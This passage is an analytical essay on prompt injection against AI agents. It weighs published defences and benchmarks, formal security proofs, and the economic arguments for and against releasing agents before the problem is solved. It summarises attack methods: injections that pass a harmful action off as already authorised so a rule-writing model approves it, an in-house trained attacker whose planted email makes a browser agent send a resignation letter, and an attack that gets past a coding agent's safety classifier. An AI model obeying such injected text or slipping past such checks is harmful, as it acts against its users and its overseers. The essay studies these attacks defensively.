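Their own benchmark has 60 tasks in shopping, software management and daily life, and the agent has to revise its plan in every one. Each task contains at least one legitimate third-party instruction that the agent must follow, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's. Pairing them with 28 attack goals produced 560 test cases. The researchers put injections only where a real attacker could plausibly put them, such as in a website's advertising banner.

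These are some of the results for agents built on GPT-4o:

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| ProtectAI, which filters suspected attacks | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Tool Filter, which selects the permitted tools at the start | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Progent, which applies rules to each tool call and updates them | 6.7% | 1.7% |
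| DRIFT, which starts from a plan and checks departures from it | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL also completed no tasks with the three other models in the main comparison. Its perfect security score means little, since an agent that can't do anything can't cause harm. ProtectAI failed because it couldn't tell the helpful instructions from the hostile ones. DRIFT, which some of the same researchers had designed, kept the most usefulness among the defences that constrain the agent from outside.

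CaMeL scored zero largely because Li and colleagues chose tasks that a fixed plan cannot complete, so the score doesn't show how often people give agents such tasks. They also told the agents to finish everything without asking the user to confirm, although CaMeL relies on asking when a policy check fails. The attack rates are less informative than the task scores because they come from one standard attack template, which Li and colleagues describe as relatively weak against the latest models.

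Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, came closest to being both useful and secure. It completed 55% of tasks, and 9% of attacks against it succeeded. But it offers no guarantee of security, and Nasr and colleagues had already broken it with adaptive attacks.

In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) argue that general agents can't avoid replanning. In their example, an agent has to fetch last week's sales from a billing service, but the address in its plan no longer exists. A useful agent would look up the new address and carry on, but one that must follow its original plan will repeat the failed request. Debugging is even harder to plan in advance, because each error message determines which file to open next.

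A planner could write branches into the program to handle some failures, but it can't cover every error in advance. Branches also add a risk, because an attacker who controls the data may control which branch the agent takes.

Fixed policies have similar problems. CaMeL's rule for payments in AgentDojo requires the recipient to come from the user. If she asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, the rule blocks the payment because the recipient's details come from the bill. If she asks it to pay Joe back for some flowers, the rule allows the payment whatever the amount, even if the agent looked up the price on a web page where an attacker had written a much larger one.

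Xiang and colleagues would let plans and policies change, and have a language model judge each proposed change. The model would see only a structured description of the change, not the raw text behind it, which would leave an attacker less room to influence it. They accept that using a learned judge rules out a complete formal guarantee. They point out that human assistants fall for phishing too, and say the realistic aim for a general agent is to make attacks difficult. One of the co-authors, Kai Greshake, wrote in a 2023 essay that nobody could safely deploy the language models of the day.

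### An attacker who knows the rules

Most tests of these outside defences used fixed attacks, which had made the twelve defences in Nasr and colleagues' study look stronger than they were. Narisetty and colleagues, who work at the agent-security company LaunchSafe, therefore ran an adaptive attack on Progent.

Progent keeps a list of the tools an agent may call and the arguments it may give them. Ordinary code enforces the list, but a language model writes it and can extend it as the agent learns more about the task. The attackers targeted that model with injected text that described the harmful action as a routine, already authorised step, hoping the model would add it to the list.

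Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, served as the agent and also wrote the rules. The test covered the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo environments and ran three times.

| | Attack success rate | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, standard attack | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

Few attacks succeeded against Progent, but the agent completed two fifths fewer tasks and the system made about fifteen times as many calls to a language model. The adaptive attack did slightly worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its polite wording, meant for the model that writes Progent's rules, also made the agent less likely to obey the attack's instructions. If so, the low success rate may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. In one of the three environments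 no attack worked even without Progent, so the comparison depends on the other two. Narisetty and colleagues tried only one handwritten template, and did not test an attack that achieves its goal using only permitted actions. The result is some evidence that rules in code are harder to beat than filters, but it is much weaker than the evidence against filters.

Security then depends on the rules being right. In *Only What You've Signed Up For*, Cardei, Pinto and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion language models, which draft a whole output and refine it repeatedly. At each refinement, their system forces details such as a file's recipient to comply with a policy. No attacks succeeded when the researchers supplied a correct policy for each task. When a language model chose the policy, security and usefulness depended on how well it chose.

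### What the proofs cover

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, November 2026) presents definitions that make it possible to prove security, and verdicts on 25 small example agents. The proof checker Isabelle verified all the verdicts.

Dongol defines security by comparing the real agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and the same outside checks, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The more obvious definition, that nothing an attacker sees ever depends on private data, would rule out a useful assistant whose owner wants it to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting.

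Take two possible values of a secret, such as two account numbers. An agent leaks the pair if an attacker can send it something that makes its visible behaviour differ according to which value is the true one. The real agent is "relatively secure" if

pairs leaked by the real agent ⊆ pairs leaked by the reference agent

An agent passes this test if an injection reveals nothing that the attacker couldn't have learned through the agent's normal work. The agent passes if an injected instruction extracts the calendar, because an ordinary meeting request would have extracted it too, but it fails if the instruction extracts a password reset code.

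The definition has a loophole. Suppose an agent is meant to tell strangers whether a single guess at a secret is correct. For any two secrets, some guess can tell them apart, so the reference agent already leaks the difference between every pair. The definition would therefore count the real agent as secure even if an injection made it reveal the entire secret. Dongol gives a stricter version that closes the loophole.

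The main theorem, which satisfies the stricter version, concerns a fence, which is a check that withdraws tools. The agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, if the fence permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. If the agent reads a stranger's email and then a secret before giving up its ability to send, the injection can act in between. But an agent that gives up that ability on reading the email can no longer answer it.

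Some of the other verdicts bear directly on products:

- If a user approves the use of the "send" tool, an injected message can use up the approval before her own reply goes out. If she approves the exact message, only that message can leave, although its timing may still reveal something.
- Labels like CaMeL's stop the quarantined model from passing on private data, but in Dongol's example they also block the honest reply.
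- Those labels miss a leak through the plan itself. If the program sends a 1 or a 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer, neither digit carries a private label, yet the choice between them can reveal private information. CaMeL has a stricter mode meant to prevent this, which Dongol has not yet modelled.
- Marking untrusted text, as spotlighting does, secures nothing unless one assumes that the model respects the marks.

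The theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call and that the times when the model obeys an injection are fixed in advance. It also assumes that every tool call and every reading of outside text passes through the monitor, and that the attacker can't see which requests the monitor refuses. Strangers must not be able to add content to any source the designer treats as trusted, which rules out a calendar that accepts outside invitations. An agent that has an unmonitored browser or keeps memories between sessions breaks these assumptions.

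Dongol also leaves out attacks that leak nothing, such as deleting the inbox, and any agent whose model chooses every call, because such an agent has no plan to compare its behavior with. The second exclusion covers the usual agent that calls tools in a loop.

### Which agents are still in dispute

An inbox assistant that only displays summaries, and can't send, delete or load anything from the web, gives an attacker no tool to misuse. An assistant that sends a message the user dictated, to a recipient she named, can follow a fixed plan. Both can still mislead her about what an email says, but a developer can keep a stranger from using an email's text to steal or destroy anything, and can check the assumptions behind that protection. Willison's 2022 call for a robust solution first gives little reason to hold these assistants back.

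Other requests require the stranger's text to cause an action. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of an assistant that must read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to the calendar. They regard such tasks as the deepest open problem in the field. This example still looks manageable. A fixed program could have the quarantined model return a yes or no and a date, so the worst result would be a false appointment. This approach works because someone can specify in advance what the email is allowed to cause.

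Some agents have to work out what to do from what they read, such as an assistant told to deal with whatever came in overnight or a coding agent whose next step depends on an error message. Many tasks for an AI browser are of the same kind. The available defences make attacks on these agents rarer or less damaging but don't guarantee that the attacks will fail, and the stricter defences make the agents much less useful. The case for waiting and the commercial reason not to wait are both strongest for these agents.

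## What is the case for waiting?

People who argue that these agents should wait don't need to predict a particular disaster. Theirs is a precautionary argument, which treats uncertainty about a serious and lasting harm as a reason to hold back. Willison, Greshake and Schneier have each supplied parts of it. For agents that work out what to do from what they read, and that can do something serious, the whole argument runs roughly as follows:

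1. Anyone who can put text in front of such an agent can attack it, and can usually try again after a failure.
2. No available defence both guarantees that every attempt fails and leaves the agent able to do its job.
3. If many people use these agents, some attacks will therefore succeed.
4. Some of the successful attacks will do serious harm that nobody can reverse.
5. Waiting would give researchers time to find better defences, or at least to learn how bad the danger is, and the benefits lost in the meantime would be worth less than the harm avoided.
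6. The companies that choose the release date gain from being early and bear only part of the losses, so their decision to release is poor evidence that releasing is wise.

Conclusion: these agents should wait until a robust defence exists, and people outside the companies have reason to press for the delay.

Even if all six premises are true, they justify waiting only until the expected harm falls below the expected benefit, which could happen long before anyone finds a guarantee. The conclusion that we should wait "until a robust defence exists" needs a further premise, that nothing short of a guarantee would reduce the harm enough. Willison tries to support this premise with his argument about attackers who retry.

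### Attackers can try again

Willison argued in 2022 that 99% protection is not enough, because attackers will keep looking for the gap. He added that a developer who uses a second language model to patch the first can't tell whether any gaps remain. He also noted that the attacks are easy to invent and copy because they need only ordinary English.

The arithmetic behind this is short. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent of one another, then all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one succeeds is

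1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attack attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 500 attempts it is above 99%. If the defender cuts the success rate per attempt to 0.1%, the chance over 100 attempts falls to about 10%, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts still has about a 63% chance.

Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a 2025 benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan that tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with strong attacks. The last column below shows the formula's prediction based on the single-attempt result.

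| Attempts | Measured success | Predicted if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | about 38% |
| 100 | 63% | about 99% |

By the hundredth attempt, the attacker has done much worse than the formula predicts, so many of the attempts must have been partly redundant. If no attack ever worked in 37% of test cases, and each attempt had a 7.5% chance of working in the rest, the success rates would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, very close to the measured ones. Three figures aren't enough to establish that the cases divide this way. If they do, further attempts would gain the attacker almost nothing, but if difficulty varies more gradually across cases, the success rate would keep climbing.

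Opus 4.5 did best of the models compared, and attacks on rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 succeeded up to 92% of the time. Later models have scored better. But a reader who saw only the 4.7% figure would not expect one as high as 63%, which is a weaker form of Willison's point.

Redundancy also protects less against an attacker who doesn't care which victim he gets. If he sends one message to each of a million inbox assistants, and each message has a 1% chance of working, he can expect 10,000 successes, whether or not the attempts are independent. He can also subscribe to the same assistant and practice on his own mailbox, so the company may never recognize his failed attempts as attacks.

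The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson described a similar imbalance in ordinary software in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). He imagined a version of Windows with a million bugs, each so obscure that testers would need a billion hours on average to find it. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds about 10,000, but there is only a 1% chance that the attacker's bug is among them. Anderson printed 100,000 bugs and 10%, but both figures are ten times too high on his own assumptions, and the correct ones make his case stronger.

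Anderson also considered possible solutions. A single repair may remove a whole class of bugs, as parameterised queries did for the common form of SQL injection. Or designers may make the part of the system that security depends on small enough to check thoroughly, although he doubted that software companies would accept the inconvenience to developers. CaMeL and the other designs that put ordinary code around a model take the second approach, so the retry argument applies mainly to agents that rely on the model itself to resist attacks.

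The formula also doesn't account for how much harm a successful attack does. Willison himself allowed that 95% protection might be good enough for some applications. At that rate, an assistant that files messages in the wrong folder may be tolerable, but one that sends patients' medical histories to strangers probably isn't. A 1% failure rate rules out a guarantee, but whether it also rules out release depends on how much harm each failure does and whether anyone can repair it.

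### What a delay could buy

Economists have studied a similar choice about wild land. If a developer floods a valley for a dam, the valley will not return to its former state, and people may later discover that they valued it more than the electricity. Arrow and Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that this possibility gives delay a value of its own, as did the French economist Claude Henry in work published the same year. The OECD calls this quasi-option value and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

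This example applies the argument to an agent, using invented numbers that count the effects on everyone. A company could let its inbox assistant send mail without the owner's approval. The feature would bring benefits of $10 million in each of two years. There is a 30% chance that the design has a flaw, in which case attackers will empty customers' mailboxes soon after release and cause a loss of $50 million before the company can react. For simplicity, the benefits are the same whether or not the design has the flaw.

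| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Release now | 10 + 10 − 0.3 × 50 = 5 |
| Never release | 0 |
| Wait a year, find out whether the flaw exists, release only if it doesn't | 0.7 × 10 = 7 |
| Wait a year, find out nothing, then release | 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −5 |

Waiting is better than releasing now or never releasing. The company gives up a year of benefits, but it avoids the loss if the flaw exists. If it could only choose between releasing now and never releasing, it should release now.

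All of that advantage comes from the information. A company that waited and learned nothing would do best to abandon the feature, for a value of 0. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) describes quasi-option value as the value of learning conditional on preservation. Here it is 7, the difference between waiting with the information and waiting without it. The net gain from waiting is only 2, because the company gives up the 5 it could have had by releasing at once. A delay is therefore justified only if the knowledge gained is worth more than the benefits that people go without.

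The result changes if laboratory tests can't reveal the flaw and only criminals attacking real mailboxes will find it. After waiting a year, the company would still face a choice between −5 and 0, and releasing now would be better. A trial with a few customers might reveal the flaw at a small fraction of the risk, though criminals may ignore a trial too small to be worth robbing. One of the main disagreements between the two sides is how much companies can learn without a release.

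The value of waiting also depends on the chance that the research succeeds. If a year of research has probability *r* of revealing whether the flaw exists, and the company otherwise drops the feature, waiting is worth 7*r*, which exceeds 5 only if *r* is above about 71%. Waiting for a robust defence is slightly different, because researchers would be trying to remove the flaw as well as find it. A complete fix would guarantee that the second year is worth 10, so in this example waiting is better if the chance of a fix within the year is above one half. Researchers have gone more than four years without finding such a fix, so a chance that high is hard to defend for any particular year.

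If the flaw would cost 80 instead of 50, releasing now would be worth −4, and the company should hold the feature back even if no one would learn anything by waiting. Option value decides the matter only when a release looks worthwhile on average but could go badly wrong. Someone who believes that agents will probably do more harm than good doesn't need option value to justify waiting.

Whether the harm can be undone also depends on the kind of attack. Data theft fits the argument best, because nobody can make a letter private again once a stranger has read it. A bank may be able to reverse a fraudulent payment, and a company with backups can restore a deleted mailbox. The company that released the agent can switch off a permission overnight, but undoing the release becomes harder once customers have arranged their work around the agent. Anderson describes such switching costs as one of the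 things that lock buyers into a technology, and a feature that thousands of offices depend on is expensive to withdraw even after its maker learns it is unsafe.

### Who bears the loss

The example counted everyone's losses, but the company making the decision may count only its own. If it bears only 10 of the 50 in losses and collects all the benefits, releasing now is worth 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 17 to the company, compared with 7 for waiting. It therefore releases now, even though waiting would be better for everyone combined.

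The leading example in Anderson's 2001 paper on incentives of this kind is fraud at cash machines. When a customer disputed a withdrawal in the United States, the bank had to prove the customer wrong, whereas in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the burden of proof was on the customer, who could almost never meet it. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. Anderson concluded that trouble is likely wherever the party able to protect a system is not the one that suffers when protection fails.

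He also explained why software companies hurry. A product that gains users early attracts developers, whose work attracts more users, and customers who have invested in it find it hard to leave. Markets like this often end up with one dominant firm. He argued that "We'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" is perfectly rational behaviour in such a market and needn't reflect bad character. Strict security measures can even make a company lose its lead by making work harder for the developers it wants to attract. CaMeL's need for written policies and its inability to complete some tasks would be a similar commercial handicap.

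An inbox assistant puts some people at risk who are not its customers. If a friend emails the owner about an illness, the assistant can read that private information, even though the friend never chose the product or accepted its terms. The owner has some reason to guard her friend's secrets, but less than she has to guard her own. Anderson mentions a similar point from the economist Hal Varian, that computer users might happily spend $100 to protect their own machines but are unlikely to spend even $1 to stop criminals from using those machines to attack Amazon or Microsoft.

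Buyers often can't reward a careful company because they can't recognise one. Anderson explained this problem with George Akerlof's model of a used-car market. Sellers have 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they offer the average, $2,000. The owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars are left for sale and the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, few people choosing between two AI assistants can judge which would better resist an attack in a stranger's email, so a company that delays its product to make it safer may get little in return. Published tests help, but Anderson warned that when vendors rather than users paid for security evaluations, the vendors had reason to look for the most lenient evaluator.

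All this gives good reason to doubt that a company's release date reflects everyone's interests. It is a weaker reason to demand a halt, because Anderson's own evidence supports another remedy. American banks kept their cash machines running while fraud was still possible, and a rule that made the banks pay for fraud gave them a motive to protect the machines properly. A law that made AI companies pay for the harm hijacked agents do might have the same effect and leave each company to judge which of its products were worth the risk.

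Liability works badly when a victim can't show what caused the loss, or when the loss is too large for the company to pay. Stolen email is an example of the first problem, because a person whose secrets are exposed may never learn that somebody else's assistant leaked them. Anderson was not hopeful about quick repairs, and expected businesses and governments to create two perverse incentives for each one that regulators removed. The argument from incentives therefore supports waiting mainly as a stopgap for harms that liability rules don't yet cover.

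### Getting used to the risk

A company may also misjudge the danger in good faith. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber seals in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had seen damage to such seals after earlier flights, although the design did not allow for any. But each of those shuttles had returned safely, and NASA and its contractor came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people depart from a rule, nothing terrible happens, and the departure gradually becomes the new rule.

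The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to language models in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a 2025 essay on his blog Embrace The Red. He thinks the AI industry risks repeating the cultural failures that contributed to the accident, "quietly normalizing warning signs while progress marches forward". By deviance he means a gradual and systematic over-reliance on what language models produce, above all in agents. He considers models unreliable and thinks designers should treat them as untrusted parts of any system.

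With the inbox assistant, for example, the company might first require the owner to approve every outgoing message. After some months without a reported theft, it might drop the requirement for people in her address book, and later for everyone. The company can point to a clean record at each step, but the defences are no stronger than at the start, and part of the record comes from a time when stricter rules were in force.

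A short clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The space shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch. If every flight had carried a 12% risk of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been about 5%. The record alone could therefore barely rule out a 12% risk, which no one would knowingly have accepted.

Agents are used far more often than the shuttle flew, which limits the comparison. Millions of uses without a known theft would be real evidence that the average use is fairly safe. But that average may not hold if conditions change. Challenger launched on an unusually cold morning, outside the conditions of earlier flights, and attackers can change the conditions deliberately. Criminals may also take little interest in agents until enough people have connected them to something worth stealing.

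The harder problem for Rehberger's argument is that people also relax rules for good reasons. Doctors, pilots and engineers drop precautions that experience shows to be needless, and until a disaster happens this can look much the same as normalised deviance. One way to tell them apart is to look at how people responded to warning signs. NASA had physical evidence that its seals were not working as designed. The equivalent for an agent is a successful attack by a researcher. A company fits Vaughan's description if it keeps receiving reports of such attacks and keeps widening the agent's permissions without improving its defences, but not if it first adds a control that blocks the reported attacks.

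In a post about the essay that December, Willison (2025) asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection without headline-grabbing cases of real economic harm. The lack of such cases might mean that the danger is smaller than he feared, though he has since predicted a disaster like Challenger. Normalisation explains how a company could be confident but wrong, but it doesn't show that any particular company is wrong.

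### Who has defended the case

Willison remained the most persistent advocate in 2025 and 2026, while Schneier and the analysts at Gartner made narrower versions of the case. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, went further on different grounds. In February 2025 she and three colleagues published *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, which argues that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. Its argument is about autonomy in general, and security is one of several concerns, so no defence against prompt injection would fully answer it. Mitchell does not oppose all AI systems. In the Institute for Security and Technology's interview *The Coming Age of Agentic AI*, she favoured rigorously curating data for specific uses and building models on that data.

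In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can and should keep control of AI, and that doing so requires neither drastic policy interventions nor technical breakthroughs. A robust defence against prompt injection would be a technical breakthrough, so their position conflicts with a demand to wait for one. But it is compatible with refusing an agent particular permissions, which is ordinary security practice.

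Headlines have sometimes made scientists at AI companies seem to support waiting. A June 2026 article by Montti (2026) in Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, is titled "Google DeepMind Admits Large-Scale AI Agent Deployment Is Unsafe Today". Its summary is milder, and attributes to one senior staff research scientist the view that any system at scale will naturally fail. That is one person's remark about large systems, not an admission by the company, and it would also be true of email or banking. The interview was probably an episode of Google DeepMind's own podcast, "When millions of AI agents meet", which the podcast directory moon.fm (2026) dates to the day before the article. About seven of its 43 minutes are on agent security and traps, and other parts cover how agents could delegate work to one another and form an economy, so it is unlikely to have included a call to stop.

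Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, gave a more direct warning in Dublin that October. According to *Google DeepMind advierte que agentes de IA podrían causar incidentes graves* (2026), a report in the Peruvian newspaper Correo, he said that agents could cause serious incidents within one or two years unless security improves, and he described recent unexpected behaviour by autonomous systems as a warning sign. This supports the premise that serious harm is likely, but he was calling for more security, not for companies to hold their agents back until they had it.

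His colleague Rohin Shah told MIT Technology Review (2026) in June that "there just isn't really a field of research for multi-agent safety yet", meaning the study of what happens when many agents interact. The same day, Google DeepMind's *Scaling AI Safety Research for a Multi-Agent World* (2026) announced up to $10 million, with several partners, for researchers to start one. Google DeepMind expects millions of agents from different organisations to be dealing with one another soon. Someone who favours waiting could cite both statements as evidence that useful knowledge is coming but that the agents may arrive first. Google DeepMind chose to fund the research and did not propose a delay.

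## What is the case for releasing before the problem is solved?

Companies that release these agents accept that some attacks will succeed. In December 2025, OpenAI announced a security update for Atlas, its AI browser, and wrote that prompt injection, "much like scams and social engineering on the web", would probably never be fully solved. If that forecast is right, waiting for a guarantee of security would mean never releasing the agents. OpenAI prefers to keep finding attacks and fixing the weaknesses they exploit while people use the product.

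### An attacker trained in-house

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains how the company looks for attacks. It used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections that work on the Atlas agent. Each attempt goes roughly like this:

1. The attacking model drafts an injection, such as a hostile email.
2. A simulator works out how the Atlas agent would behave if it met that email during a task.
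3. The attacking model receives a full record of the simulated run, including the agent's reasoning and every action.
4. It revises the draft and runs the simulation again, several times, before it commits to a final attack.

OpenAI doesn't show users the agent's raw reasoning, so a criminal who practises on his own Atlas account never sees it. OpenAI hopes that its access to this reasoning, along with its computing power, will keep it ahead of outside attackers. Some of the attacks it produced this way steered the agent through tens or even hundreds of steps, and some used strategies that neither OpenAI's human testers nor outside researchers had reported.

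In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacking model plants an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Later the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While working, the agent finds the email and sends the resignation letter, and it never writes the reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users. The updated agent notices the planted email and asks the user what to do, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*.

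The fix deals with one class of attack, but attackers can still look for others. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security firm Aikido, raised this objection in Nolan (2025), *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*. He said such testing catches obvious failures but doesn't "change the underlying dynamic", and he doubted that the trade-off made sense for everyday users. Atlas had also been available since October, so its users had presumably been exposed to the newly found attacks for weeks.

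### How much of the learning needed a release?

None of the four steps involves the public. OpenAI owns the attacking model, the simulator and the agent, and it says the method's main benefit is finding attacks before criminals do. It could have run the same loop for another year before releasing Atlas. This part of the learning argument therefore supports waiting.

Releasing a system gives its developer information about real attackers and users. OpenAI can copy the techniques it sees criminals use and train against them. Anthropic gave a similar reason for testing its Chrome extension with invited customers. "Internal testing can't replicate the full complexity of how people browse", it said in a statement that SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. It wanted to see what users asked for, which sites they visited, what unsafe things they did and how hostile content appeared in practice.

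The extension went on general release to paying customers about a year later. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* lists three sources for the attacks the company trains against: its own automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use. It doesn't give the number of attacks from each, so outsiders can't tell how much customers' use contributed.

Outsiders can also attack an agent without putting any customer at risk. Fernando Irarrázaval set up a test assistant with a secret file and invited people to extract the secret by email. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and nobody succeeded, though the challenge cost him $500 in model fees and got his Google account suspended. Willison (2026), in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, took the result as a sign that model makers' training was working, but thought 6,000 failures gave no guarantee against a more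 sophisticated attacker. Criminals with a valuable new method also had little reason to reveal it for a worthless secret.

Outside researchers can make most of their contributions through a pilot or a public challenge, without a wide release. A wide release also shows what criminals will bother to do when there is something to steal, but the company learns this only when they rob its customers.

### Are people any harder to fool?

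Employers let people handle money and mail even though swindlers sometimes fool them. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds. Some customers lie, and a few make threats. The employer expects some of these attempts to succeed, so it uses ordinary software to limit refunds. On this view, an agent should face similar limits, and it is fair to judge it by how well a person would do the same job.

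The best evidence on supervision comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software on a programmer's computer. In manual mode, it asks for permission before many actions. In auto mode, a classifier reviews each action instead and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment.

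Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a specially built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the command did not run it, because only the displayed text had changed. The researchers also tested the automatic check on the same commands.

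Of the testers, 143 refused, or 13.6%. The automatic check blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Check blocked the command | Check let it through |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding human approval to the automatic check would have stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed. Testers also refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

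The testers had none of their own files to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a paid study could do real damage. But customers working on their own projects approve 97% of permission requests, so the testers may not have been unusually careless. The same customers reject 39% of Claude Code's plans. They seem to use their judgement when the agent asks about something substantial, and to stop reading when it asks about every command.

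The study compares two ways of supervising an agent, not an agent with a programmer working without one, so it can't show that agents are harder to fool than people. It does weaken one of the exemptions Willison made in 2022, which covered systems where a person stands between the model and a dangerous consequence. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that the check was better than constant approvals but noted that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He asked for more independent confirmation and preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

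The planted commands were also not designed to get past the check. Within two weeks of the change in default, Rehberger reported an attack that was designed to, and said it worked 80% of the time. The attack got Claude Code to run malicious code that came with a download. In a few runs, Claude noticed the problem and tried to stop the program, but the check blocked the command.

Schneier and Raghavan think the comparison with people is too favorable to the models. In their January 2026 article on Schneier on Security, they imagine a drive-through customer who asks for a burger and the contents of the cash drawer. Almost any worker would refuse. People have instincts about risk, experience of whom to trust, workplace procedures and a manager to ask, and they tend to pause when something feels wrong. The testers' results suggest that this pause is unreliable by the fiftieth request of a session,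 and Schneier and Raghavan themselves describe a man who posed as a police officer on the phone and persuaded restaurant managers to strip-search employees. Their point about procedures is stronger, and it supports OpenAI's advice to limit what an agent can do.

The Decoder objects that comparing the two shifts responsibility onto users, because scams exploit human weaknesses while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw that only the vendor can fix. A victim loses the same money either way, but the difference affects who should pay for the loss, and a company can't excuse a defect in its product by pointing out that people are gullible.

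People also differ from one another. If a thousand clerks receive the same fraudulent letter, each will judge it separately, and the first to become suspicious can warn the others. But copies of one agent share the same weaknesses, so a message that works on one will probably work on many.

### Four cents a session

A defence that sometimes fails can still be good enough if attacks are rare and the agent is useful. Suppose that attackers reach one session in 10,000, that 2% of those attacks succeed, and that each success costs the victim $20,000. The expected loss per session is

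1/10,000 × 0.02 × $20,000 = $0.04

The first two figures are invented. The third is close to the average loss per complaint to the FBI's internet crime centre in 2025. FOX 7 Austin's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report* (2026) reports 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses, or about $20,700 per complaint, though cryptocurrency scams account for more than half of the money.

If the agent saves its user a dollar's worth of time per session, that outweighs an expected loss of four cents. Across 100 million sessions a year, there would be 200 thefts and $4 million in losses, against $100 million in benefits. The average harm per theft would have to reach $500,000 before the losses cancelled the benefits. This is a strong argument for releasing the agent to ordinary users for ordinary tasks, even without a guarantee of security.

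The calculation assumes that the frequency of attacks does not depend on their success rate, but criminals who find a method that works will use it more. Suppose someone discovers a flaw that makes half of all attacks succeed, and for one week attackers reach one session in 100. If that week has 2 million sessions, attackers would commit 10,000 thefts and steal $200 million.

| How often such a week occurs | Average loss per session |
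|---|---|
| Never | $0.04 |
| Once in ten years | about $0.24 |
| Every year | about $2.04 |

Release still looks worthwhile if such a week comes once a decade, but not if it comes every year. Stopping the attack after one day would also cut the cost of the flaw from $200 million to about $29 million. That is a good reason for OpenAI to invest in its loop, but a fast fix isn't always available. Håkon Måløy found a way to make hidden instructions copy themselves from one Word document to another through Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Microsoft had 144 days to work on the problem before he published, but as Willison noted in July 2026, it still had no remedy for the whole class of attack.

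Losses that happen at the same time are also harder to insure. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's misfiring agent, but not a failure at a shared supplier that caused a thousand losses at once. He called this "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk", according to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*.

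Insurers are already preparing to withdraw from covering AI-related damage. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude such damage from corporate policies. If the insurer won't pay and the company that made the agent can't, the victims bear the loss themselves, and an average of four cents does little to help someone who has lost $20,000.

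The example also treats every harm as a sum of money. If banks reversed nine in ten of the fraudulent payments, the expected loss would fall to 0.4 cents. Someone could put a price on a leaked medical record, but the expected loss would then depend almost entirely on that price. The expected-loss argument is therefore most convincing for agents whose worst mistakes can be undone with a refund or a backup.

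### What a delay costs

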